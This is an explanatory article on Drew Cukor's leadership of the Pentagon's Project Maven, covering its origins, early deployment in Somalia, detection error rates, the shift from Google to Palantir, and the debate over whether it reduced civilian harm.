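# Drew Cukor and the running of Project Maven

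## Who is Drew Cukor, and what was he put in charge of?

Drew Cukor is a retired US Marine Corps colonel and former intelligence officer. From 2017 to 2021 he was chief of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that brought commercial artificial intelligence into military intelligence, first to search drone video and later to help develop targets. He ran the program's daily work under a general who directed it and a deputy secretary of defense who sponsored it.

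Much of what the public knows about Drew Cukor comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), an excerpt from her book on the program, she writes that she spent almost a year trying to persuade him to talk before they met in mid-2024. He then spoke with her every Friday for a year, she told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She also interviewed many other people, but the story of his early career relies heavily on his own memory.

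### From Kandahar to Palantir

Cukor served for more than 25 years and deployed to the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his official biography, cited in FedScoop's *Head of Project Maven to depart for JPMorgan Chase & Co*. Manson rounds his service up to three decades.

Her book begins a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when US forces moved to seize the airport at Kandahar in southern Afghanistan. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) writes that Cukor had mapping software, Microsoft Office and some of the military's own programs there. The names of al-Qaeda targets went into Excel tables and the links between people went into PowerPoint diagrams, but none of these tools helped much. Cukor and a young Marine had also brought a server that took up a whole seat on the helicopter. They set it up in a room where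 fighting had blown in the windows, and by Cukor's account they mainly used it for heat.

Cukor complained, as Manson explained it to Hendrix, that the United States had very sophisticated weapons but nothing comparable for handling intelligence. Homemade bombs were the main cause of American deaths and injuries in Iraq and Afghanistan, and fighting them depended a good deal on plain record-keeping. Cukor could not get that information routinely because he was working from paper and old programs. He also objected to the separation between the people who gather intelligence and the people who carry out operations, and later tried to use AI to get around it.

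The first software that impressed him came from Palantir, a data analysis company backed by the CIA. He visited the company in about 2009, after a more junior Marine introduced him and sent Palantir some of his papers. In 2011 he helped US forces in Afghanistan start using its platform, and he told Manson that it was an immediate hit, with 250 users within eight weeks. The platform combined data from separate sources, such as fingerprints and weather patterns, that might be relevant to how the Taliban made their bombs. It once showed that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times. Presumably the records of those raids already existed, but nobody had put them together.

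The figure of 250 users is Cukor's own. General Toolan, the Marine who commanded in southwestern Afghanistan at the time, also found the software useful. The Washington Times (2012) quoted him praising Palantir's performance and saying that it had shortened "countless analytical functions". He hoped the Marine Corps would make it a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a program with an established place in the budget.

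### More video than anyone could watch

By the middle of the decade Cukor was working at the Pentagon for Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence. Shanahan had arrived in 2015, and his problem was that drones filmed far more than analysts could look at.

According to Gregory Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, one drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of it. Thousands of people did this work, and much of it was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the counts into a spreadsheet or slide. The department had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years, but nobody looked at most of the data.

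Leaving drone footage unwatched meant losing useful intelligence. When a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. But in ITIF's *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (2021), a podcast from a Washington think tank, Shanahan recalled analysts staring at screens for 12 hours at a time. On a 12-hour flight, sometimes 10 hours of video showed only clouds, the drone flying back and forth, or ground where nothing was happening. The military could not realistically add 1,000 analysts to do this work, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), which covered a speech Shanahan gave that year.

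Computer vision, which is software that finds and labels objects in images and video, offered a way to automate the dullest part. The software has to learn from examples, so people first mark and name each truck or person in thousands of pictures. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable internal values, then processes the same pictures, and training changes those values until the network's answers come close to the human ones. Once trained, the program examines new footage frame by frame and draws a box around each match, with a label and a confidence score. These marks are called detections, and they can be wrong.

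Allen reports that people had to label more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. It needed that many because a truck looks different from another height or angle, at another resolution, or among other trucks. A detection shows only that a vehicle is present and where it is, so an analyst still has to work out who is driving and whether it matters.

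None of this was new outside the military. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a clip that the Maven team used in a presentation. In the clip, James Bond rides a motorcycle through a market while labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" appear on the objects around him.

### The white dot

Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that the program began with Cukor's idea of using AI on drone video. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's second-ranking official, liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model could only put a white dot on the screen every time a specific object appeared, but that was enough to impress Work.

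The demonstration showed that a startup could produce something visible for a sum that was tiny by the standards of a defense budget. Shanahan told ITIF that the department's own laboratories did world-class research on AI but had nothing that troops could use within six months to a year. Cukor kept the dot in mind, and later wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot and get its coordinates.

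Stanford Law School's speaker biography *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph P. Larson III* describes the origins of the Maven team without mentioning Cukor. Larson, a Marine reserve intelligence officer and lawyer, had worked as a strategist for a Silicon Valley software company before he returned to active duty in 2016. According to the biography, he led the intelligence office's first working group on AI. The group presented recommendations to the deputy secretary, who then reassigned it to form the Maven team. Larson became the team's deputy chief.

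Shanahan has given two accounts of how Project Maven began. In the ITIF podcast, he said that he gave the video problem to a Marine colonel who worked for him, evidently Cukor, though Shanahan did not name him, and that companies then pointed to computer vision as the answer. In an earlier interview, given to a military journal in November 2017 and published as OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), he said that Project Maven "already existed" under Will Roper, whose Strategic Capabilities Office was trying out AI on overhead imagery, and that his own people joined forces with Roper and kept the name.

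Most of this can be true at once. Someone can lead a working group without having come up with its idea, and a general can pass on a problem without knowing the solution. Manson credits Cukor specifically with choosing computer vision as the first project, and Larson's biography does not contradict her. On a podcast, Shanahan gave companies more of the credit for that choice, but he still described the colonel going out to look for an answer. The broader claim that Cukor invented Maven as a whole is weaker. It rests on a book for which he was a principal source, and Shanahan, speaking only seven months after the team was founded, traced the project to another office. Cukor probably picked the application and drove it forward while several people around him were already working on military AI.

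### What Work ordered

Work created the team on April 26, 2017, in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and it was "cross-functional" because it drew on several parts of the department. Work wrote that the Pentagon had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and needed to move much faster.

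The first task was narrow. The Maven team was to field technology that would automate, or help people with, the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). Work gave it three duties:

- organize the labeling of data, and develop, buy or modify the algorithms
- work out what computing power the job needed and how to get it into place
- build the results into existing programs of record, in bursts of 90 days

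Ninety days is very short for the Pentagon, where a new system commonly takes years to reach troops. The memo's later paragraphs were much more ambitious. If the first sprints succeeded, the team was to move on to other areas of defense intelligence. It was also to consolidate the defense intelligence agencies' existing AI and automation initiatives, which was a lot to ask of a new office and likely to annoy the people already running them.

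All of this concerned intelligence, and the memo does not contain the word "target". But Manson reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI for targeting too.

Work made whoever held Shanahan's job the director. The under secretary for intelligence would oversee the team, along with a steering group of senior officials from the Joint Staff, the military services and the department's legal office. But the team was to report directly to Work, with monthly updates, the first due by May 1, five days after he signed.

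The memo names no chief and provides only for a "project office" to support the team. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, an article from that summer about a talk Cukor gave in July, lists him as chief of the team, within the part of the intelligence office that supports troops in the field. Manson told Hendrix that Shanahan was the public figure and Cukor "led the real doing of it." Only one general separated Cukor from the deputy secretary, whereas a colonel in the Pentagon would normally have many more layers above him.

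Allen counts six founding members of Project Maven, none of them an expert in AI or even in computer science, so their first job was to find experts in companies and universities and to win over the analysts who would have to use the product. Shanahan recalled that they started with no money and had to scrape together several tens of millions of dollars. By December 2017, Allen put the program's cost at about $70 million. Cukor was largely responsible for bringing in Google and later Palantir.

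He also outlasted both of his superiors. Work left office in July 2017, less than three months after he signed the memo. Shanahan left at the end of 2018 to become the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a new organization meant to spread AI through the rest of the department. Cukor stayed with Maven for almost three more years.

### Departure for JPMorgan Chase

Cukor left Maven in late 2021, as Kraus reports. FedScoop reported that he had told colleagues he would depart on a Friday to join the bank JPMorgan Chase. In an ITIF podcast published on September 20, 2021, Shanahan said the Marine colonel was "still there". *Cameron Stanley*, the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's official biography of Cukor's successor, lists Stanley as chief from 2021 to 2022. Together, these sources point to a handover in the last months of 2021, but they don't establish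 the exact day.

Sankar and Hart, two Palantir employees who admire Cukor, write in *AI is a tool for the American worker, not his replacement*, an excerpt from their book, that he held the post for five years. Counting from Work's memo, he held it for about four and a half.

Cukor became head of AI transformation at JPMorgan, according to his Informa Connect speaker profile, *Drew Cukor*. He was doing that work for the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, when Manson first met him. By September 2025 he was in charge of data and analytics at TWG Global, and by May 2026 he was president of TWG AI, a firm that advises companies on adopting AI. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor never took a job at Palantir. In *I helped build the Pentagon’s AI transformation*, a magazine commentary for business executives, Cukor (2026) credits Maven's success less to the technology than to the senior leaders who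 "fought for it personally and bureaucratically."

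## What did Cukor say in public about Maven's aims, its pace and an AI arms race?

In July 2017, about three months after the Maven team was formed, Cukor explained its work at the Defense One Tech Summit, a conference run by a military news site. The Department of Defense published an account of the talk.

Cukor committed the department to putting algorithms onto government systems by the end of the calendar year, to pick out objects in huge quantities of video and still images. The software would begin with 38 classes of object that the military needed to find, especially in the fight against ISIS. According to Kraus, the team met the deadline, in Somalia.

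Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do twice as much work as before, and possibly three times as much. This was a fairly modest goal, since even a threefold improvement could have left a lot of the footage unwatched.

He also warned that the government could not buy a finished AI system from anyone, at least not yet. An algorithm, he said, was about 75 lines of code in the programming language Python, sitting inside a larger "software-hardware container." Most of the labor went into everything around those lines, and he described it roughly in this order:

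1. Sort, clean and label the data. Cukor considered this "inherently governmental" work, so a large group of the department's own analysts and engineers was doing it, with a commercial company providing labeling services on both classified and unclassified networks.
2. Get computing power, including graphics processors, the chips that do the many simultaneous calculations involved in training a neural network.
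3. Hold a competition to choose companies that could supply algorithms for the department's data.
4. Build an interface between the software and the people using it, integrate the algorithms into existing systems, and field them.
5. Keep improving each algorithm for as long as it stays in service.

The last step explains Cukor's remark that "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." Unlike ammunition, a computer vision program still needs work after the army takes delivery of it, because the objects it has to find and the places where it has to find them keep changing.

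Congress and the Pentagon let some programs buy things faster than the normal rules permit, and Cukor said these powers gave Maven about 36 months. The team would use that time, which ran to the middle of 2020, to explore which jobs the government should keep and how best to use industry for the others.

Manson told The Wire China that Cukor always thought it would take 20 years to change the military's bureaucracy and culture. That is compatible with the three-year figure, since a team can install software that quickly without changing either. But someone who heard only the three-year figure could easily have expected the job to be nearly done by 2020.

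### The arms race, and where China comes in

"We are in an AI arms race," Cukor told the summit. The department's account then has an ellipsis, followed by his explanation that the race was happening in industry, where the big five internet companies were pursuing AI heavily. He said Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had started calling Google an AI company instead of a data company. Cukor also cited $36 billion of commercial investment in the previous year. He called the state of the art in computer vision "stunning" and gave part of the credit to researchers at four American universities.

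The department's account does not mention China. The closest it comes is a separate quotation from Work's memo about "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors." As published, Cukor's remark is about companies racing each other while the Pentagon tries to use what they build, so it is a mistake to quote it as a warning about China. China may still have come up, because the writer cut something between the remark's first and second sentences.

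Other officials used the phrase "arms race" differently. In April 2018 Mike Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that there might be an AI arms race but "we are not yet in it," according to the Center for Public Integrity. Griffin was talking about a race between countries. He thought America's adversaries understood the uses of machine learning very well and that the Pentagon should too. At the same conference the Air Force's vice chief of staff, Gen. Stephen Wilson, named China as the competitor. Unlike Griffin, Cukor said the race had begun, but both men wanted the department to try harder.

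Cukor's known public statements about China come from his later career in business. In one, the podcast episode *AI Adoption as a National Security Priority*, Faggella interviewed him for a series on the United States, China and artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By the host's summary, Cukor argued that the United States should worry less about what it blocks and more about what it adopts, and that the country that combines people and machines most completely would set the pace for the rest. The episode notes are undated but place him at TWG Global, so he had already left JPMorgan.

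In the other, the magazine commentary of May 11, 2026, Cukor wrote that China's edge, for now, "isn't superior technology. It's superior integration." He cited figures from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that ranked the United States 24th in the world in AI use. American adoption was 28.3 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates.

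Cukor gives no comparable figure for China. His evidence is "AI Plus," the Beijing government's initiative to embed AI in manufacturing, health care, education and other fields. The initiative shows what China's leaders want, but not whether Chinese factories and hospitals have done it. Cukor's firm also sells advice on adopting AI, so he has a commercial interest in persuading American executives that they are behind. Still, his argument is close to the one he made in 2017, when he also thought that the technology already existed and that the hard part was getting a large organization to use it.

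Manson found that Cukor had an earlier, less public concern with China. She reviewed a 2017 draft paper in which he wrote that the government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments. According to Manson, he wanted defense spending to tie the new commercial AI market to America before companies looked for customers in China. A startup with no buyers will sell to whoever pays, but if the Pentagon pays first, the company has a reason to stay and its investors have a reason to fund another one. It isn't clear whether the draft itself mentions China or whether Manson learned of that motive from her interviews.

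This makes the summit remark seem more concerned with geopolitics than it does on its own. If the race was taking place in industry, a government could compete by buying from companies.

Cukor developed his worry about China alongside other officials. Before Maven began, he attended what its members called the Breakfast Club, a group of senior defense and intelligence officials who met to discuss how the United States could keep its technological lead. Work sometimes joined them. Manson told The Wire China that Work believed China had spent ten years studying how America fights and was finding ways around its firepower. Work thought AI and autonomy would be the next technologies to keep the United States ahead, as nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had done.

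Maven began over the Middle East and Africa because American drones were flying there and producing the video. The military command responsible for the Pacific was very hard to persuade, which surprised Manson.

Cukor also commissioned Stratfor, a private firm that sells geopolitical analysis, to study future threats to the Marine Corps. Kraus quotes from a draft in which Stratfor argued that a country "not prepared to wage existential war because it is rare faces catastrophe." The draft is undated and could predate Maven, since it concerned the Marine Corps. The quoted line does not name an enemy. The draft shows that at some point, while America was fighting insurgents, Cukor was paying for advice about very large wars.

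The blurb for Bloomberg Businessweek's *Project Maven, the Dawn of AI Warfare*, a podcast episode about Manson's book, goes further. It describes Cukor as driven by the deaths of American troops and "the prospect of war with an AI-equipped China". That is probably a fair summary of what he told Manson, but the evidence from 2017 itself is thinner and consists mostly of one draft about investors.

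### Was the public right to think Maven had nothing to do with targeting?

Cukor assured the summit that "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon" and said it would complement the human operator.

In 2017 Cukor was offering to automate only detection, which is the first step toward selecting a target. After a detection, someone still has to check the object's location and surroundings and decide whether hitting it would be lawful and worthwhile. A commander then has to approve the strike.

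The assurance proved accurate for years. Maven's first algorithms were nowhere near good enough to choose anything, and an Army corps did not begin testing how Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting until 2020, according to Kraus. Manson, who did some of her reporting on the system in 2023 and 2024, told Hendrix that the users' own decision process had six points at which a human was involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and the human was becoming a supervisor at one. People still made the final decision to strike.

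The assurance was also limited to what would happen "soon," which would not normally cover the nine years to 2026. By then Manson was reporting that at least two secret weapons programs, one for the air and one for the water, had AI targeting systems that could find, select and kill targets without a human. The military intended them for the defense of Taiwan. She does not say in that passage that the systems came out of Maven.

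In 2017 Cukor left out the aim of targeting, which by Manson's account he and his backers had "from the outset." Work told her that he had always seen AI as a step toward autonomy. He divided autonomy into "at rest," a digital system that would find targets and act as mission control, and "on the move," AI aboard drones and other unmanned machines. Manson also learned that the Maven team was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles. Campaigners feared this, among other things, and she concludes that their fears were well founded.

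Much of this evidence is what people remembered years later, after targeting had become Maven's best-known use, and people tend to recall having intended whatever succeeded. By Manson's own account to The Wire China, the word "targeting" did not come up even in the team's internal discussions for several years. That could mean the aim was vaguer in 2017 than the founders now believe.

Manson has a better explanation for the silence. AI targeting was untested and bound to cause controversy. Targeting also belonged to the operations side, so an intelligence office that announced plans for it would have started a dispute over who controlled targeting. The founders did not want Maven to fail before it had begun. Their memories also fit Cukor's later decision to commission a targeting platform as soon as he could find a company to build it.

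Work said something similar publicly, but in less detail, in a discussion published by the think tank CNAS (2020). He said he had hoped Maven would show the whole force what computer vision could do, but it had stayed mostly on the intelligence side, without a broader use for operators. He did not mention targeting there, but his disappointment suggests that Maven was meant to do more than save analysts time.

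Cukor's 2017 wording was true of the near term but seriously incomplete about the aim. He did not say that Maven would never be used for targeting, and some of what he said suggested that it could be, such as his statement that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects." The Pentagon was also fairly open in budget documents, which the Center for Public Integrity described in April 2018, about eventually wanting to put the analysis on the drones' own sensors and to expand AI rapidly into "other mission areas." Manson told Hendrix that people at the time said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. She did not name them, and if they knew what Cukor and Work had in mind, that statement was false.

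Cukor's private agenda also went beyond targeting. He told Manson that AI could help commanders ask the right questions and prepare for war properly, and that he wanted fewer mistakes in which American forces killed civilians, allies or each other. In Maven's early days, he gave some of the companies supplying algorithms a book about civilians who rescued women whom ISIS had abducted from the Yazidi religious minority. Kraus writes that Cukor believed better intelligence from AI might have made an American rescue mission possible. The argument sounds sincere, and it was also a shrewd one to put to engineers who might have doubts about working for the military.

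### His remarks in 2026

In 2017 Cukor said that the algorithms would "augment and complement" the work of the person using them, but in the 2026 commentary he wrote that at Maven "Workflows were dismantled, not augmented," and that it "was never a pilot program." He was urging executives to reorganize their companies, so he had a reason to make Maven sound more radical than it had been. But the later account is also closer to the ambition Manson describes than anything Cukor said at the 2017 summit.

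He was more guarded in an interview that March with Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the Pentagon was in court with the AI company Anthropic over the terms for military use of its models. Cukor predicted "an adjudication, a review," and asked, "Where does the human belong in this process?" The article does not include the question he was answering, so he may have meant the conduct of the war, the dispute with Anthropic, or military AI in general.

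Albergotti presents the interview in the context of an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, which killed more than 160 people, or more than 170 by other counts. No connection to Maven has been proven. On March 31 Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the strike unclear, and a guest on Science Friday cited a New York Times report that US officials thought AI was probably not to blame. Cukor had left the program more than four years before the strike.

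Cukor made his most searching comments to Manson. At their first meeting he told her three times that war is terrible. He also said that the problem with war had always been the humans, who are "materially corrupt, inefficient," and "get tired." Later he was less sure that machines would solve this problem. He said the technology had "dark parts" and that Americans should know its flaws while they used it. He thought that wealth, stability and distance from enemies had helped the United States develop such tools, but did not excuse it from using them carefully. He asked, "We have all this tech; are we the best custodians of it?" The question appears in Manson's book, which she finished before the war with Iran, so he was not responding to Minab.

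## How did Cukor get AI into use so quickly, and how well did it work?

Cukor met his end-of-year deadline in 2017 largely because he sent out software that did not yet work well. Manson calls this one of his most controversial decisions. Cukor argued that troops had to use AI in real operations, both to improve it and to learn how far to trust it.

There was a technical case for this. Manson told NPR that some of Maven's early models had learned from wedding pictures and could recognize cake tiers, bridal veils and grooms' suits (Texas Public Radio, *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, 2026). Engineers at home could retrain such a model on drone footage, but they could not know in advance which mistakes it would make over unfamiliar ground, or which of those mistakes would infuriate analysts.

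Cukor knew the product was poor. He said other people saw AI as "just a bag of potato chips". He expected the algorithms to improve, and in the meantime he wanted to build the computer systems, the display and the habits that better algorithms would need.

He also saved time by running the stages of the work in parallel. In a normal defense purchase, Allen explains, one organization decides what a product must do, another develops it and a third puts it into service, and each finishes before the next begins. The Maven team labeled data, built computing clusters, trained algorithms and collected users' comments at the same time. Users tried rough versions before the labeled data set was complete, so the developers found out early when they were going wrong.

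"If it breaks the law, don't do it," Cukor would say, but Manson told Hendrix that he minded much less about breaking policy. She meant the cybersecurity safeguards and internal checks that software had to pass before it could run on military systems. Some of the team admitted to cutting corners wherever they could. Some of those checks were probably pointless, but Cukor was deciding which ones mattered while he had a deadline to meet.

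Cukor was stricter about the use of AI in war itself. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, he believed from the start that humans should make the final decisions about targets and that the laws of war should apply to AI as they do to other methods of fighting.

### Somalia

In December 2017 the Maven team took its algorithms to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used. Manson told Hendrix that the military services were resisting Maven, so the team turned to people it already knew, and one member knew a commander in Somalia. Manson said a failure there would also upset fewer people.

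*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven's software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high." That was true for the program and perhaps for the Americans at the base, but not obviously for Somalis living under the drones.

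The team ran the software on live video of operations. As a precaution, it did not use the software to direct those operations, and analysts watched the same video.

The first difficulty was getting the algorithms to run on old military systems without the cloud computing that would make the job easier today. The next was that the boxes the software drew around objects flickered. It examined each frame separately, so it might find a stationary truck in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again in the one after that. The software also marked far too many things. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, mentions clouds that the software labeled as flying school buses.

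Operators were furious, Manson told NPR. They disconnected the software, and Kraus quotes her saying it "may as well have been in a closet." The obvious weakness in Cukor's method is that a bad first week can destroy the trust that early use can build, and user feedback can't improve software that nobody has switched on.

The team recovered by sending a contractor who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts, in effect as free labor. The contractor persuaded them to try the algorithms again, and together they adjusted how detections appeared on the screen. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a colored blob. The choice mattered because a blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder.

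Then, during a live American raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even the helper whose job was to sell Maven had thought it would never work. The find began to change the minds of Maven's more skeptical supporters, although Manson says the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years.

### How could Allen call it an "incredible success"?

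Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong. But on December 21, 2017, weeks after the first algorithms went into use, Allen wrote of the project's "frankly incredible success" and said its military users strongly praised the technology.

Allen was mostly judging how the Pentagon had bought and built the system. By that standard he had good reason to be impressed, because a new team had gone from funding to operational use in about six months. He gave no error rate. He was also writing very early, and the users he described had given feedback during development and worked on the campaign against ISIS in the Middle East. Manson reports that Maven went into use in Iraq and Syria in the same month as in Somalia, so the users who praised it may have been a different group from those who unplugged it.

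Software with an error rate above one half can also be of some use. Suppose it draws ten boxes and six are wrong. If one of the other four is around a hidden gunman, it may help an analyst, provided that checking the six bad boxes doesn't distract him from something worse. The error rate also leaves out objects that the software missed. Still, Allen's claim that Maven had delivered a "game-changing AI capability" was premature, because Maven had delivered a quick way of getting AI to troops but the AI itself was weak.

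Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, where it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. It improved, but a model that worked in one place could fail in another. The Economist's review cites models that were right 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Manson's book reports that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10 percent.

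Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometer it examined, or a thousand in an area ten kilometers by ten.

### From Google to Palantir

Cukor regarded Google as the best AI company in the world and wanted its best people. He first tried DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, but told Manson that he could not get a reply. He then tried Google Brain, another of the company's research groups, also without success. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers, took the work.

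Cukor wanted algorithms to find and classify objects in drone video. He also wanted his clickable map of the battlefield, which Manson calls a "Google Earth for war." She told Bateman that the map was contentious even within the Maven team.

In 2018 Google employees found out about the contract and protested against their company taking part in "the business of war." Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. Because of the protest, Cukor lost his map, and much later he lost Google's algorithms too. The algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

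Cukor turned to Palantir for the map, having used its software in Afghanistan. He called Aki Jain, an early Palantir engineer he hadn't been in touch with for a while, and asked to visit. Then he flew out to make his pitch.

Cukor wanted a single screen that would bring together every intelligence feed. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyze the data as well, not just build a fancy display for other people's analysis. Cukor persuaded the company, and over about six months it developed a pilot in competition with other organizations, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Some of the competitors dropped out. Manson thinks Cukor always expected Palantir to win, and some people accused him of favoring it. Palantir's pilot became Maven Smart System.

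Palantir earned little from the work at first, Manson heard, but it gained a foothold in a department where its business had seemed to be winding down. The company also often irritated its customers. Even its supporters in the Pentagon asked it to stop putting its branding on a government project, and Cukor told the company that people found it arrogant. Jain then went on what he called a listening tour.

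Before the new platform, users generally added Maven's detections to whatever program they already used to watch drone video, so a bad algorithm left them with very little. The platform's map combined many sources, which made it useful even when the AI was mediocre. This probably explains much of Maven's later success, and it makes that success weak evidence of the algorithms' accuracy.

### What it grew into

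Cukor had been gone only a few months when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Maven's algorithms were poor at first because nobody had trained them for snow or for Russian tanks, especially tanks with their turrets blown off. American staff called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business to ask for better ones, gathered more satellite pictures and had models retrained overnight. The Economist's review says the program cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine, and that training one could take 10,000 accurately labeled images.

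By May the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets meant to avoid suggesting that the United States was fighting Russia directly. Each often included a slightly imprecise location, an elevation and a time. On some days the corps passed along 70, and its record was 267. Manson told Hendrix that Maven still wasn't good enough, but that its backers could now argue inside the Pentagon that Maven Smart System was very helpful.

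NATO acquired a version of Maven Smart System in the spring of 2025, and by that October ten of its members were trying to get it for their own forces. Bot Mutiny reports that in 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders the system would become a program of record.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raised it to 5,000, the official said. According to Manson, these models speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than finding targets in pictures.

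These figures are one unnamed official's estimate of what the military could do, and hitting a target also takes an aircraft or a missile. In the war with Iran, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 12,000 by early April, an average of roughly 300 a day. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that it used AI tools, and Manson has reported that Maven Smart System was among them. She cautions that AI may not have been the reason for the first day's pace.

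### Has Maven saved civilians?

On November 18, 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm in war, published a joint investigation. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi compared Airwars' data on Somalia for the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and the two years after. The numbers in the table come from Bot Mutiny, except for the last row, which is derived from them.

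| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Had deaths per strike stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest reflect the higher toll per strike, but the numbers behind that comparison are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Chance alone would produce a difference in rates at least that large about a quarter of the time.

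Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. According to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, Airwars' data show 19 strikes in 2016, the most up to then. If the two counts are comparable, some 45 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017. The annual rate would then have risen from about 45 just before Maven to about 76 after it, a much smaller increase than the table suggests.

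Looser rules for strikes are a good explanation for the earlier climb. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, while previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack. Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions in which a strike killed three civilian men on November 12, 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Shabibi acknowledges the looser rules and adds that officers lower down the chain of command could now approve strikes. It would be more informative to start in March 2017, once the rules had changed, and compare the months just before Maven with the months just after.

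The data are uncertain because Airwars counts deaths that local sources report, and it is often hard to tell whose aircraft was responsible. According to an article on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online, Airwars' broad criteria can lead it to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for declared or likely American strikes since 2007. Shabibi's figures therefore probably include some strikes with weaker attribution. The military's numbers are not a serious alternative. In early 2020 the military admitted to two civilian deaths in Somalia, when Airwars counted at least 71, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

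The largest gap in the evidence is that Maven's part in each strike is classified. Nobody outside the government can tell which strikes used it, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. His data cannot show that Maven killed civilians, nor could they reveal any modest benefit. Finding "no evidence" that Maven reduced harm is therefore weaker than finding evidence that it did not, though it does count against claims that the benefit is established.

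Supporters rely on individual cases instead, and some of them do explain how AI could save lives. One Google engineer who opposed the contract complained that people who make that claim "don't really specify how." In one case, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the military later ran Maven on the same video, the software found him in under a second. A human stopped the strike, but 40 seconds could easily have been too long. Manson also told NPR that Maven sometimes picked out Marines during a battle quickly enough for US forces to account for them before calling in a missile.

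Other claims are harder to test. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a Maven team member wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the program. Maven had no part in that strike, and there is no way to know whether it would have changed the outcome. Another member, who had seen US forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human," but Maven mistook trees for people, which suggests that it can be.

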